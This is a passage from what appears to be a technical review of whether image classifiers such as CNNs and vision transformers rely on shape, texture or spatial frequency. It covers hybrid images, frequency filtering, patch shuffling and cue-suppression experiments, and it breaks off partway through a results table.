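The CNNs used arrangement mainly within small regions. Even on sketches, accuracy improved little with windows wider than 47 pixels, which cover only 4 to 5 percent of the picture. Farahat and colleagues also looked for the smallest crop from which each network could still recognise an object. They cropped a correctly classified picture to 75 percent of its width and height from each corner, enlarged the crops, and repeated the process with every crop that the network still classified correctly.

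Networks with larger windows could recognise objects from smaller crops. The one with 227-pixel windows could recognise a zebra from its face or a patch of stripes. Adding the second network also reduced the crop size needed, but not if the researchers had scrambled the lists during training. The networks seem to have used spatial relations to build more distinctive parts, and then recognised the object from one of those parts.

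Farahat and colleagues explain this as a compromise. A simple feature, such as a short curve, appears in many kinds of object, while a complete outline identifies an object well but changes with its pose. Features of intermediate size are both distinctive and common enough to be useful, so training favours them even in a network that could learn the whole shape. If they are right, the preference for local information comes partly from the task, so changing the network's design would not necessarily remove it.

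The experiment has two limits. The scrambling during training used one fixed order, so the information about arrangement was still there in principle, though small filters could hardly use it. The networks were also all purpose-built CNNs, so the results show what CNNs can learn more than what a standard ResNet-50 does with a photograph. Vision transformers allow a similar test without a special network, because shuffling on a grid that matches the tokens moves whole tokens and creates no edges inside them.

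## Frequency filtering and hybrid images

Shuffling a photograph moves its parts and adds false edges. Filtering by spatial frequency leaves every part in place and removes either the coarse or the fine variation in brightness. Researchers can also add the coarse variation from one picture to the fine variation from another, which produces a hybrid image with two whole objects in the same place.

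### Spatial frequency and blur

Vertical stripes that fade smoothly from dark to light and back four times across a picture have a spatial frequency of four cycles per image. A picture 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one dark pixel and one light one. Any greyscale picture is a sum of wave patterns like these, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position, which can be calculated with the Fourier transform.

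A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and weakens the high ones, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. The usual low-pass filter is the Gaussian blur, the same weighted averaging that begins the Canny edge detector. Averaging hardly changes a broad stripe, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, but it mixes the dark and light halves of a narrow stripe into grey. If the blur has a standard deviation of σ pixels, a wave with a frequency of f cycles per pixel keeps this share of its strength, or amplitude:

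G(f) = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels halves the amplitude of image content at about 0.187/σ cycles per pixel. For σ = 2, that is 0.094 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 10.7 pixels, which gives 21 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide.

| Frequency (cycles per image) | Width of one cycle | Kept by the blur | Left in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 pixels | 96% | 4% |
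| 10.5 | 21 pixels | 84% | 16% |
| 21 | 11 pixels | 50% | 50% |
| 42 | 5 pixels | 6% | 94% |

A simple way to make a high-pass picture is to subtract the blurred picture from the original. The result is mostly flat grey, with thin light and dark lines along the contours and some fine surface detail. The blur has no sharp frequency cutoff, so a wave at 21 cycles appears at half strength in both the blurred and high-pass pictures.

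### How to make a hybrid

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, give the standard formula:

H = A × G₁ + B × (1 − G₂)

Here A and B are two pictures expressed as waves, and the multiplication applies to each frequency separately. G₁ is the low-pass filter for A, and 1 − G₂ is the high-pass filter for B. Each filter has its own cut-off, the frequency at which G falls to one half.

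If both cut-offs are at 28 cycles per image, the hybrid contains half of A and half of B at that frequency, and the two pictures interfere. With cut-offs of 16 and 48, it contains only 12 percent of A and 21 percent of B at 28 cycles, which leaves a gap between their frequency ranges. Oliva and colleagues show the same two faces combined in both ways. With overlapping filters, the hybrid looks ambiguous from close up. With a gap, it looks clearly like a woman from close up and like a man from a distance.

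The two images in a good hybrid also need to be partly aligned. In one example, the top of a coarse elephant lies along the horizon of a finely detailed landscape, so from close up the elephant's edge looks like part of the horizon. In an ordinary photograph, a contour appears at the same place in neighbouring frequency bands. A hybrid's coarse and fine bands don't match in this way, and Oliva and colleagues suggest that people therefore see one picture and dismiss the other as noise. The mismatch also makes hybrids unlike the images in a network's training set, so distribution shift is a problem here too.

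### What people see

One of the hybrids looks like a tiger from close up and a cheetah from far away, because people's sensitivity to detail depends on the number of cycles per degree of the visual field. Suppose a hybrid is 20 centimetres wide, with the coarse animal at 10 cycles per image and the fine animal at 50. From one metre away, the picture covers about 11 degrees, so the fine animal is at about 4 cycles per degree, roughly where human vision is most sensitive. From ten metres, the fine animal is at about 44 cycles per degree, close to the limit of human vision even for strong contrasts, while the coarse animal is at about 9 and still easy to see.

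Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception*, tested whether changing a picture's size can substitute for changing the viewing distance. Eight people stood at distances between half a metre and six metres from hybrid faces and judged which of the two component faces each hybrid resembled more. Another 18 people sat one metre from a screen that showed the hybrids at matching sizes. The two groups gave very similar results.

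What people see in a hybrid can also depend on what they have just seen. When they walked backwards from one, they kept seeing the face shown in fine detail from about a metre further away than their judgements of static pictures predicted. Walking towards it had no such effect. A classifier usually handles each picture separately, so the fair comparison is with human judgements of single pictures.

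Viewing time and task, as well as distance, affect which image people use in a hybrid. Oliva and colleagues describe experiments in which Schyns and Oliva showed people hybrids of a coarse scene, below 8 cycles per image, and a fine one, above 24. After 30 milliseconds people named the coarse scene, but after 150 milliseconds they named the fine one. In a later experiment with hybrid faces shown for 50 milliseconds, people used the coarse face to judge emotion, but used both faces equally often to judge gender. They did not notice that there were two faces.

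Human vision therefore has no fixed preference for one scale that a network could match. A comparison needs to state the viewing distance, the viewing time and the question people answered.

### Does low frequency mean shape?

Researchers often treat low spatial frequencies as shape and high frequencies as texture, which is partly right. Blur removes fur and wood grain but leaves an object's position and rough proportions. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe low frequencies as carrying coarse, global structure and high frequencies as carrying fine detail and local texture. They also describe people as relying almost entirely on shape "coded in the LSF range" (low spatial frequencies). However, there are several problems with equating the distinction between low and high frequencies with the one between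 shape and texture.

Sharp contours need high frequencies. A row of black and white bars with four cycles across the picture is the sum of a 4-cycle wave and weaker waves of 12, 20, 28 cycles and so on, which are one third, one fifth and one seventh as strong. The 4-cycle wave alone produces soft bars without exact borders. The higher waves sharpen the borders, so removing all the high frequencies removes shape information.

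Line drawings are mostly high-frequency. For a long black line two pixels wide, about 64 percent of the energy (squared amplitude) lies above 21 cycles per image, compared with less than 1 percent for a black bar 150 pixels wide. A silhouette and its outline therefore have very different frequencies, even though they have the same shape. VGG-19 did far better on Baker and colleagues' silhouettes than on their outlines, although it should have done well on the outlines if CNNs simply relied on high frequencies.

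**Coarse texture and colour survive blur.** Zebra stripes 10 pixels wide have about 11 cycles per image, and a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels leaves 82 percent of their contrast. The same stripes photographed from half the distance have about 6 cycles per image, so a texture's frequency depends on the camera position as well as the animal. Large areas of colour have even lower frequencies, and the average colour of an image has a frequency of zero.

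An experiment by Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, shows how the labels "high-frequency" and "low-frequency" can mislead. They trained a small vision transformer to separate altered photographs of faces from unaltered ones. Each altered photograph had faint stripes one or two pixels wide over the whole picture, which they call a high-frequency cue, and a white square 15 pixels wide, which they call a low-frequency cue. The network's attention was mostly on the striped areas, which they take as evidence that networks capture high-frequency features more easily.

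But the white square has sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, and the stripes covered over 200 times as much of the picture. Wolff and Wolff found that networks tend to rely on the cue that covers more pixels, which could explain the result without a frequency bias. When the researchers smoothed away the stripes with an edge-preserving filter, attention moved to the square, whose border was still sharp.

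Oliva and colleagues stress that both pictures in a hybrid have a coherent global interpretation, so hybrids are not a version of the cue-conflict test. A network that names the tiger in the fine detail may have used the tiger's outline and the shape of its face, and one that names the cheetah in the coarse detail may have used the cheetah's colour.

### Hybrid images and networks

Borji (2022), in *CNNs and Transformers Perceive Hybrid Images Similar to Humans*, made hybrids from ten photographs of each of ten kinds of fruit. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of fruits, he blended every photograph of one with every photograph of the other at seven filter settings, giving 90 × 100 × 7 = 63,000 hybrids. Five CNNs and one vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet, labelled them.

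The models named the fruit shown in coarse detail more often at low filter settings and the one shown in fine detail more often at high settings. The two curves crossed for all but a few pairs, such as orange and lemon. Borji concludes that the models' predictions qualitatively match human perception, but he ran no experiment with people, so he based the comparison on his own judgement of the pictures.

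Borji varies the filter's "cutoff frequency" from 1 to 19 but doesn't define the term. Raising a true cutoff frequency would let through more of the coarse fruit image and favour the fruit, but he found the opposite. The number is probably the standard deviation of the blur in pixels, which is how Pal (2020) uses "cutoff frequency" in *A Deeper Look into Hybrid Images*.

If so, and if the pictures were 224 pixels wide, the blur's cut-off ranged from about 42 cycles per image at the lowest setting to about 2 at the highest. At the lowest setting, the hybrid is an almost sharp photograph of the first fruit plus a few faint lines. At the highest, it is an almost complete photograph of the second fruit on top of a coloured haze. Nearly any system that can recognise the photographs would switch from one fruit to the other somewhere in between, so the crossing of the curves is weak evidence of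 human-like vision. It is more useful to compare where the curves cross for each model and for people looking at the same hybrids.

Colour may also explain why the models named the coarse fruit. A lemon blurred beyond recognition is still yellow, and the coarse part of a hybrid probably carries most of the colour. Greyscale hybrids would show whether the models relied on the fruit's form.

Borji changed the filters, whereas a person looking at a hybrid changes the distance. A network has no viewing distance, but changing the resolution of its input has a similar effect. Shrinking a hybrid from 224 to 56 pixels removes everything above 28 cycles per image, roughly as walking away does for a person. Enlarging it back to 224 pixels makes the object cover the same number of the network's filters as before. Padding it with grey instead leaves the object smaller, and the network may fail for that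 reason. Brady and Oliva found that people responded to size much as they did to distance, which supports this substitution for people.

Newer methods make better hybrids. *Factorized Diffusion* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2024) uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once for each of two text descriptions. The program then combines the low-frequency part of one estimate with the high-frequency part of the other. Because the two objects develop together, their contours fit together without manual alignment. In a comparison with hybrids by Oliva and colleagues, 77 people consistently preferred the generated ones for quality and for how well they showed the two objects.

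Geng and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well each hybrid matched its two descriptions. They blurred every hybrid by several amounts and kept the best score, since the two objects are clearest at different resolutions. These scores measure the quality of the hybrids, not which object CLIP would name in the unblurred picture. Dedicated hybrid tests of vision-language models are hard to find, though these models could be asked the questions people answer, such as whether the picture contains a second object.

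### Networks trained on one part of the spectrum

Models can also be tested on filtered versions of a single picture. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) splits photographs from CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide, into low- and high-frequency parts at a fixed frequency. The paper shows eight pictures for which a ResNet-18 gave the right label to the original and to the part above 12 cycles per image, but the wrong label to the part below. People find the low-frequency versions almost identical to the originals and can hardly make out anything in the high-frequency ones.

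The researchers selected these eight, so the examples show only that frequencies people hardly notice can decide a network's answer, not how often this happens. In a separate experiment, they trained new networks on only one part of each picture and tested them on the unfiltered test pictures, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Split (cycles per image) | Trained on the part below | Trained on the part above |
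|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 20% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% |
| 12 | 75% | 10% |
| 16 | 77% | 13% |

All eight networks reached at least 93 percent accuracy on their training pictures. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises much better than the link between high frequencies and labels. But the comparison favours the low frequencies, because a blurred picture looks far more like the unfiltered test pictures than a high-pass one does. Testing the networks on new pictures filtered in the same way as their training pictures would show how much of the gap is due to distribution shift.

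Networks trained on whole pictures also seem to learn the coarse part first. After one pass through the training set, a ResNet-18 could correctly label about 40 percent of the training pictures using only frequencies up to 4 cycles per image. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise the pictures, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies.

Studies differ in which frequencies they call "high" and "low". Twelve cycles per image is high for a picture 32 pixels wide, which can hold only 16 cycles in each direction, but fairly low for one 224 pixels wide. Brady and Oliva's coarse faces had a cut-off of 30 cycles per image. A finding that CNNs use "high frequencies" on CIFAR-10 therefore gives little evidence about whether they use fur on ImageNet.

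### Noise in one band at a time

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) covered frequencies with noise instead of removing them. Their method, critical band masking, came from research on hearing. If noise in one frequency band makes objects unrecognisable, the viewer probably depends on that band. If the noise has no effect, the viewer either doesn't need that band or can ignore the noise.

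The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, made them grey and reduced their contrast to 20 percent, so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white.
2. They added noise at four strengths in seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, meaning that its upper limit was double its lower limit, as in 28 to 56 cycles per image.
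3. For each band, they found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50 percent.
4. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to these thresholds. The curve gives the frequency at which the viewer is most sensitive to noise, how sensitive it is there, and how wide the sensitive range is. They call this range the viewer's channel.

Fourteen people did the task online with no time limit, and 76 networks labelled the same pictures. The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found about the same width for recognising letters and detecting striped patterns. The network channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, about a fivefold range of frequencies, in a vision transformer to almost 6 octaves in a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Six octaves is a 64-fold range, which covers nearly all the frequencies a picture 224 pixels wide can contain.

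The human result also fits poorly with the idea that people recognise objects from low frequencies. The band people rely on is in the middle of the range, well above the frequencies of the coarse blobs in most hybrids. Noise at the lowest frequencies had little effect on people.

The method has limited precision. The noise bands were an octave wide, so the experiment could hardly have found a channel much narrower than that. Each network saw fewer than 40 pictures for each combination of band and strength, so an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Sampling error of this size is unlikely to explain the large difference between people and networks, but it makes comparisons between individual networks less certain.

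A wide channel may also not mean that a network uses all the frequencies in it. Noise can disturb a network by producing filter responses that compete with those to the object, even if the network ignores that band in ordinary photographs. The CNNs that Wichmann and Geirhos describe failed on noisy pictures but beat people after training on them, so sensitivity to noise depends a lot on training. Subramanian and colleagues themselves note that, in people, removing a band gives different results from covering it with noise.

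### Channel width and shape bias

Subramanian and colleagues then compared each network's channel with its shape bias on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images. Each additional octave of channel width was associated with a shape bias about 22 points lower. Width alone explained 29 percent of the differences in shape bias between networks, and adding the channel's position and peak sensitivity raised this to 51 percent. People fit the trend, with the narrowest channel and the highest shape bias.

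The relationship is strong for such a simple measurement, but it has several possible causes. The networks with high shape bias included vision transformers and CNNs trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Large and varied training sets could make networks both better at ignoring noise and more likely to use shape, without either causing the other. Subramanian and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to tell whether the link is causal. Nearly half of the variation remains unexplained.

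Among ResNet-50s given increasing amounts of adversarial training, those with wider channels, which are less like the human one, were more robust to the tiny, calculated changes of an adversarial attack. The three channel properties together explained 66 percent of the differences in robustness in this group. Earlier studies found that adversarial training also increases shape bias. If it did so here, these networks had both wide channels and a relatively high shape bias, contrary to the overall trend.

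Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, despite contrary data from their adversarially trained networks. Testing the suggestion requires changing a network's frequency preference and measuring the effect.

### Changing the preference directly

Shao and colleagues (2026) built on an earlier finding that networks become more robust if their internal activity resembles activity in the human brain. They trained ResNet-18 networks to label photographs in 50 ImageNet categories while each network's second-to-last layer learned to match fMRI recordings from one region of the visual system. The networks matched to later stages of visual processing withstood attacks better than those matched to earlier ones.

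To see which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers attacked it and measured the frequencies of the changes that fooled it. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. They compared seven brain-matched networks and three controls with an ordinary network. Networks that had shifted towards the human channel of 28 to 56 cycles were more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for those above 56.

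A direct experiment contradicted the conclusion suggested by the 0.98 correlation. The researchers trained new networks with 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures altered by phase scrambling. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of every wave but moves the waves in chosen frequencies to random positions. Contours exist only where waves line up, so scrambling destroys the objects in those frequencies. Scrambling everything outside one band pushes the network to rely on that band.

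| Band left intact in the altered pictures | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| Human channel, 28 to 56 cycles | worse, and more so with 50 percent altered |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | about the same or slightly better |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | worse |

The training shifted the networks' reliance to the intended frequency bands. The shift was much larger in the networks biased towards low frequencies than in the brain-matched ones, but the low-frequency networks became only modestly more robust and not much more similar to the brain recordings. Scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, though less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies.

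Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations, not the main reason that networks with those representations are robust. Training on altered pictures can teach a network which frequencies to use, but not which features to extract from them. Shao and colleagues used one small architecture and changed its frequency preference only through its training pictures, and they acknowledge that building the preference into the network itself might work differently.

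The study concerns robustness, but a similar problem arises with shape bias. The correlation between channel width and shape bias is much weaker than 0.98, and no comparable experiment here shows that narrowing a network's channel would make it use shape. A direct test would be to train networks with phase scrambling and evaluate them on cue-conflict images and silhouettes.

### Inferring shape use from a frequency preference

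Two networks from earlier experiments show that the frequencies a network uses need not indicate whether it uses shape. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches cannot relate the distant parts of an object, but it can respond to the average colour of each patch, which survives heavy blur, so it could depend partly on low frequencies without any access to global shape. After further training on drawings, Singer and colleagues' VGG-16 could label most detailed line drawings, which are mostly high-frequency but contain little surface texture.

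Phase scrambling keeps the amount of each frequency in a photograph but changes how the waves line up. A fully scrambled photograph no longer shows an object, so the shape depends on that alignment.

A blur test can still rule out the use of fine texture. A blur with a standard deviation of 8 pixels has its cut-off at about 5 cycles per image, so it removes most detail finer than about 20 pixels from dark to light. A network that can name a greyscale picture after this blur is not using fur or wood grain, but it may be using the object's overall form, a few large markings or the layout of the scene.

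Combining filtering with rearrangement could separate these possibilities. One hybrid could pair a coarse cat with a fine elephant, and a second could be the same except that the cat's head is reflected to face the wrong way for its body, as in the silhouettes of Biscione and colleagues. If a network names the cat equally often in both, its preference for low frequencies does not depend on how the cat's parts are arranged. If it switches to the elephant only when the head is reflected, it has probably used the cat's global shape.

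## Removing one cue at a time: do CNNs depend on texture or on local shape?

A network's preferred frequencies don't show which cue it needs in an ordinary photograph. To find out, Burgert and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) weakened shape, texture and colour in turn in the same 800 photographs and compared the losses in accuracy. Weakening texture reduced CNNs' accuracy only a little, but weakening local shape reduced it a great deal, so they concluded that CNNs depend mainly on local shape. A July 2026 preprint repeated the comparison with different manipulations and found the reverse. The dispute is largely about how to tell whether two manipulations do equal damage.

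### Three objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in a cue-conflict image also carries colour and pieces of contour, and that it covers the background as well as the object. They also object that the icons on the response screen may have steered people towards shape.

Kim and colleagues independently support the first objection. For each category, they compared networks' accuracy on each half of the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge maps. Accuracy on the shape half correlated with accuracy on edge maps but not on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture half also correlated with accuracy on the shape pictures, which suggests that the textures contained some shape information. Wolff and Wolff's finding that white backgrounds tripled a ResNet-50's shape answers supports the second objection.

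There is less evidence for the third objection. Geirhos and colleagues told participants to click on the category they saw and to guess if unsure, without mentioning shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own experiment, but they didn't show people the cue-conflict images with the written names, so the size of any icon effect is unknown.

### How the experiment worked

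Burgert and colleagues used the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test, with 50 photographs in each. They picked the photographs that a trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, adding some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens. Every photograph appeared in five versions:

- the original
- shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid, to suppress global shape
- shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid, to suppress local shape
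- smoothed with a bilateral filter, to suppress texture
- converted to greyscale, to suppress colour

Twenty people each saw one randomly chosen version of each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern. They then chose one of 16 category names from an alphabetical grid or clicked "not clear". Every 100 trials, they were asked to click a deliberately wrong category as an attention check.

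Burgert and colleagues tested eight CNNs and four transformers on the same pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 themselves, using only random crops and mirror images as augmentation, and used pretrained versions of the other models. For each picture, they added up a model's probabilities for all the ImageNet labels in the right category and counted the answer as correct only if the total exceeded 0.5.

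### The bilateral filter and the checks on each manipulation

A Gaussian blur weights neighbouring pixels only by their distance, so it softens an object's outline along with its fur. A bilateral filter also takes into account how similar the neighbour's colour is:

weight = exp(−d²/2σₛ²) × exp(−c²/2σ_c²)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour in pixels, c is the difference in colour, and the two σ values set how quickly the weight falls as each increases. Burgert and colleagues used a neighbourhood 12 pixels wide with σₛ = 75 and σ_c = 170. Distance hardly matters at these values, because it lowers the weight of a neighbour six pixels away by only 0.3 percent.

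Their parameters have the names used in OpenCV, a software library that calculates c by adding the differences in red, green and blue. Suppose a grey pixel on the cat has a value of 100 in each colour. A neighbouring hair pixel at 120 differs by 60 in total and gets a weight of 0.94, so the filter averages the two almost completely. A bright wall pixel at 220 differs by 360 and gets a weight of 0.11, so the edge between cat and wall stays fairly sharp.

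The filter therefore separates weak contrasts from strong ones, which is not quite the same as separating texture from shape. For example, it can blur the outline of a grey cat on a grey sofa but preserve a leopard's black spots.

To check the manipulations, the researchers compared altered and original pictures on four measures:

- **Local variance** is the average variation in brightness within windows 11 pixels wide.
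- **High-frequency energy** is the share of the picture's energy above 11 cycles per image.
- **Edge similarity** compares maps of edge strength.
- **Gradient correlation** compares the direction and size of brightness changes at each position.

The texture score is the average of the first two, and the shape score is the average of the last two. Both scores are 1 for an unaltered picture. Bilateral filtering reduced the texture score to 0.52 and the shape score to 0.80. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels reduced them to 0.35 and 0.66. Shuffling in a 6 by 6 grid left the texture score at 1.00 and reduced the shape score to 0.18.

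The filter thus removed about half of the cue it targeted, and the shuffle removed more than four fifths of its target. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but they give no reason to think the two manipulations were equally strong. The texture score also measures texture only loosely, because 11 cycles per image is low enough for an object's contours to contribute much of the energy the score counts.

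### Accuracy after each manipulation

The table gives retained accuracy for people and six of the 12 models, and the last column gives accuracy on the original pictures.

| Viewer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
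| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 | 0.856 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (recent CNN) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| CLIP's ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy without fine texture and just over a quarter after the 6 by 6 shuffle. That shuffle also reduced accuracy the most for every other model and for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture, and that the original cue-conflict result may have reflected a reliance on local shape. They also conclude that better training can reduce this reliance, since the two ResNet-50s have the same architecture. The transformer in CLIP came closest to people on every manipulation except greyscale, where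 EfficientNet was slightly closer.

The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between models and people. A model that gave "dog" a probability of 0.4 and every other category much less would be marked wrong, although a person equally unsure would probably click "dog". When the researchers counted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50's figure for the 6 by 6 shuffle rose from 0.276 to 0.361 and ConvNeXt V2's from 0.647 to 0.748, almost the human value. The order of the manipulations, on which their main conclusion rests, stayed the same.

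The choice of pictures and categories probably makes texture look less important than it is. A photograph that a ResNet-50 classifies confidently is likely to contain several useful cues, so losing one does little harm. Telling dogs from cars also takes less surface detail than telling one dog breed from another. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 0.62 after bilateral filtering and 0.24 after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Texture mattered more on this full set, particularly for classes such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, but 88 percent of classes still lost more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering.

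The filter is strong enough to reveal texture dependence in some networks. ResNet-50s trained on aerial photographs, where many classes are surfaces such as fields and residential areas, lost much more accuracy when the images were filtered than those trained on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. These results support Burgert and colleagues' view that the task partly determines which cues a network relies on.

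### How much of the shuffling loss comes from the cuts?

Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the seams in a shuffled picture by copying only them, as lines two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled photograph. They ran this test with an 8 by 8 grid.

| Network | Retained accuracy with lines only | With full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.55 | 0.34 |
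| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

Shuffling does more than add lines, but the lines alone lower the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about half as much as full shuffling does, and the modern ResNet-50's by about two thirds as much. The modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt V2 score almost the same on shuffled pictures, but lines are a serious problem for the ResNet-50 and a minor one for ConvNeXt V2. Two networks can therefore retain equal accuracy on shuffled pictures without relying equally on local shape.

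Training with CutMix, whose pasted rectangles also leave seams, may explain much of the variation between models. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, seven models were trained with CutMix and four without it, excluding CLIP, whose entry looks doubtful. After the 6 by 6 shuffle, the seven CutMix models kept 44 to 73 percent of their accuracy, and the other four kept 22 to 42 percent. This is suggestive at best, because the CutMix models also differ in other ways, and several are newer designs. Training one architecture with and without CutMix, under otherwise identical conditions, would show whether CutMix is responsible.

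### What surviving a 3 by 3 shuffle shows

A model can do well on shuffled photographs and still use global shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83 percent of its accuracy when its pictures were cut into nine squares and shuffled, but people kept 96.5 percent, and they do use global shape, because they had trouble with Baker and colleagues' rearranged silhouettes. The shuffled photographs were easy for people because a square 75 pixels wide can hold a whole face, as well as fur and colour, and any of these may be enough to identify the object.

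A high score on this test therefore shows only that a network can do without global shape while the other cues are present. Removing the surface cues as well would be more informative. Burgert and colleagues did something like this with networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other sets of everyday photographs. The networks kept more accuracy with only shape than with only texture, and almost none with only colour.

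However, the "shape" pictures in that experiment were greyscale photographs smoothed with the bilateral filter, so they still contained strong markings. The "texture" pictures were greyscale and shuffled, and shuffling had added artificial edges. The comparison shows that smoothed photographs are easier than shuffled ones, but it doesn't isolate global shape. Shuffling silhouettes in a 3 by 3 grid would isolate it better, because silhouettes have no surface detail.

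### Is structure at 37 pixels shape or texture?

The claim about local shape depends almost entirely on the 6 by 6 shuffle. Its squares are 37 pixels wide and those in the 3 by 3 shuffle are about 75, so the difference between the two results comes mainly from structure between those sizes. Structure of that size could be what most people would call a part, such as a dog's muzzle, or a texture, such as a patch of leopard spots.

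Papers define texture and shape differently, so their definitions do not settle the question. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repeated patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, and they count the contours of parts as shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a texture, as they define it, can contain local shapes. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which uses the same shuffling and rotation of patches, calls what survives inside a patch "local texture" and treats the loss of accuracy as a sign that a network uses large-scale shape. The same drop in accuracy would therefore be evidence of local shape use for Burgert and colleagues and of global shape use in *The Shape of Events*.

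The manipulations can also misclassify a network. Suppose a network recognises leopards only by their spots. It would keep its accuracy under the bilateral filter, because the spots are dark marks on light fur and would stay visible. It would lose accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, which would cut through many of the spots and the pattern they form. The experiment would then wrongly classify the network as relying on local shape.

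The accuracy lost when patches are shuffled may not distinguish local shape from texture, and BagNets make this difficulty clearer. The largest BagNet classifies images using only windows 33 pixels wide. About 45 percent of all possible windows fall entirely inside one square of the 3 by 3 shuffle, where squares are 75 pixels wide, but only about 2 percent do in the 6 by 6 shuffle, where they are 37 pixels wide. A BagNet would therefore probably keep much more of its accuracy under the 3 by 3 shuffle than under the 6 by 6 one, as the basic ResNet-50 did, whether it relied on local shapes such as beaks or textures such as feathers. Running BagNets through the experiment would test this.

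### A common scale for damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that accuracy may fall after a manipulation because the network relies heavily on the cue, or because the manipulation destroyed a lot of useful information. A larger loss after shuffling than after smoothing is therefore evidence about the network only if both manipulations destroyed comparable amounts of useful information.

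They argue that Burgert and colleagues' four measures can't establish this. Moving a picture sideways by five pixels leaves the object just as recognisable but sharply lowers edge similarity and gradient correlation, because the edges no longer line up with the originals.

Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder a manipulation makes it to tell the categories apart. They rebuilt the set of 800 photographs by Burgert and colleagues' method and calculated the index as follows:

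1. Shrink each picture to 128 pixels and divide it into one, four and 16 regions, which gives 21 overlapping regions in all. In each region, measure the strength of light-dark patterns at different positions, scales and directions in each colour. These measurements use wavelets, which are short wave patterns, and involve no trained network.
2. Standardise the measurements and compress them to at most 512 numbers per picture. Then find up to 15 combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures.
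3. Describe the altered pictures by the same combinations, and compare how well the categories separate before and after the manipulation.

The separation of the categories is the ratio

J = S_B / S_W

where S_B, the scatter between categories, adds up the squared distances from each category's average to the overall average, weighted by the number of pictures. S_W, the scatter within categories, adds up the squared distances from each picture to its category's average. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The index is

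SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

Suppose the unaltered pictures have S_B = 600 and S_W = 300, so J is 2. If blur pulls the category averages together and spreads out the pictures within each category, so that S_B and S_W both become 450, J falls to 1 and the SDI is 0.5. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as separable as before.

Jiang and colleagues removed texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which moves the points of a grid laid over the picture and stretches or squeezes the content between them. This bends contours without cutting them. They applied both manipulations at many strengths and plotted retained accuracy against SDI. Over the range of SDI that both covered, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that, under these manipulations, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

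### Did the matching reverse the result?

Jiang and colleagues matched the damage across manipulations, but in the same experiment they also replaced shuffling with grid distortion and the bilateral filter with blur. They also report retained accuracy at a single setting of each manipulation, chosen without matching the damage.

| CNN | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
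| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| Inception v3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |
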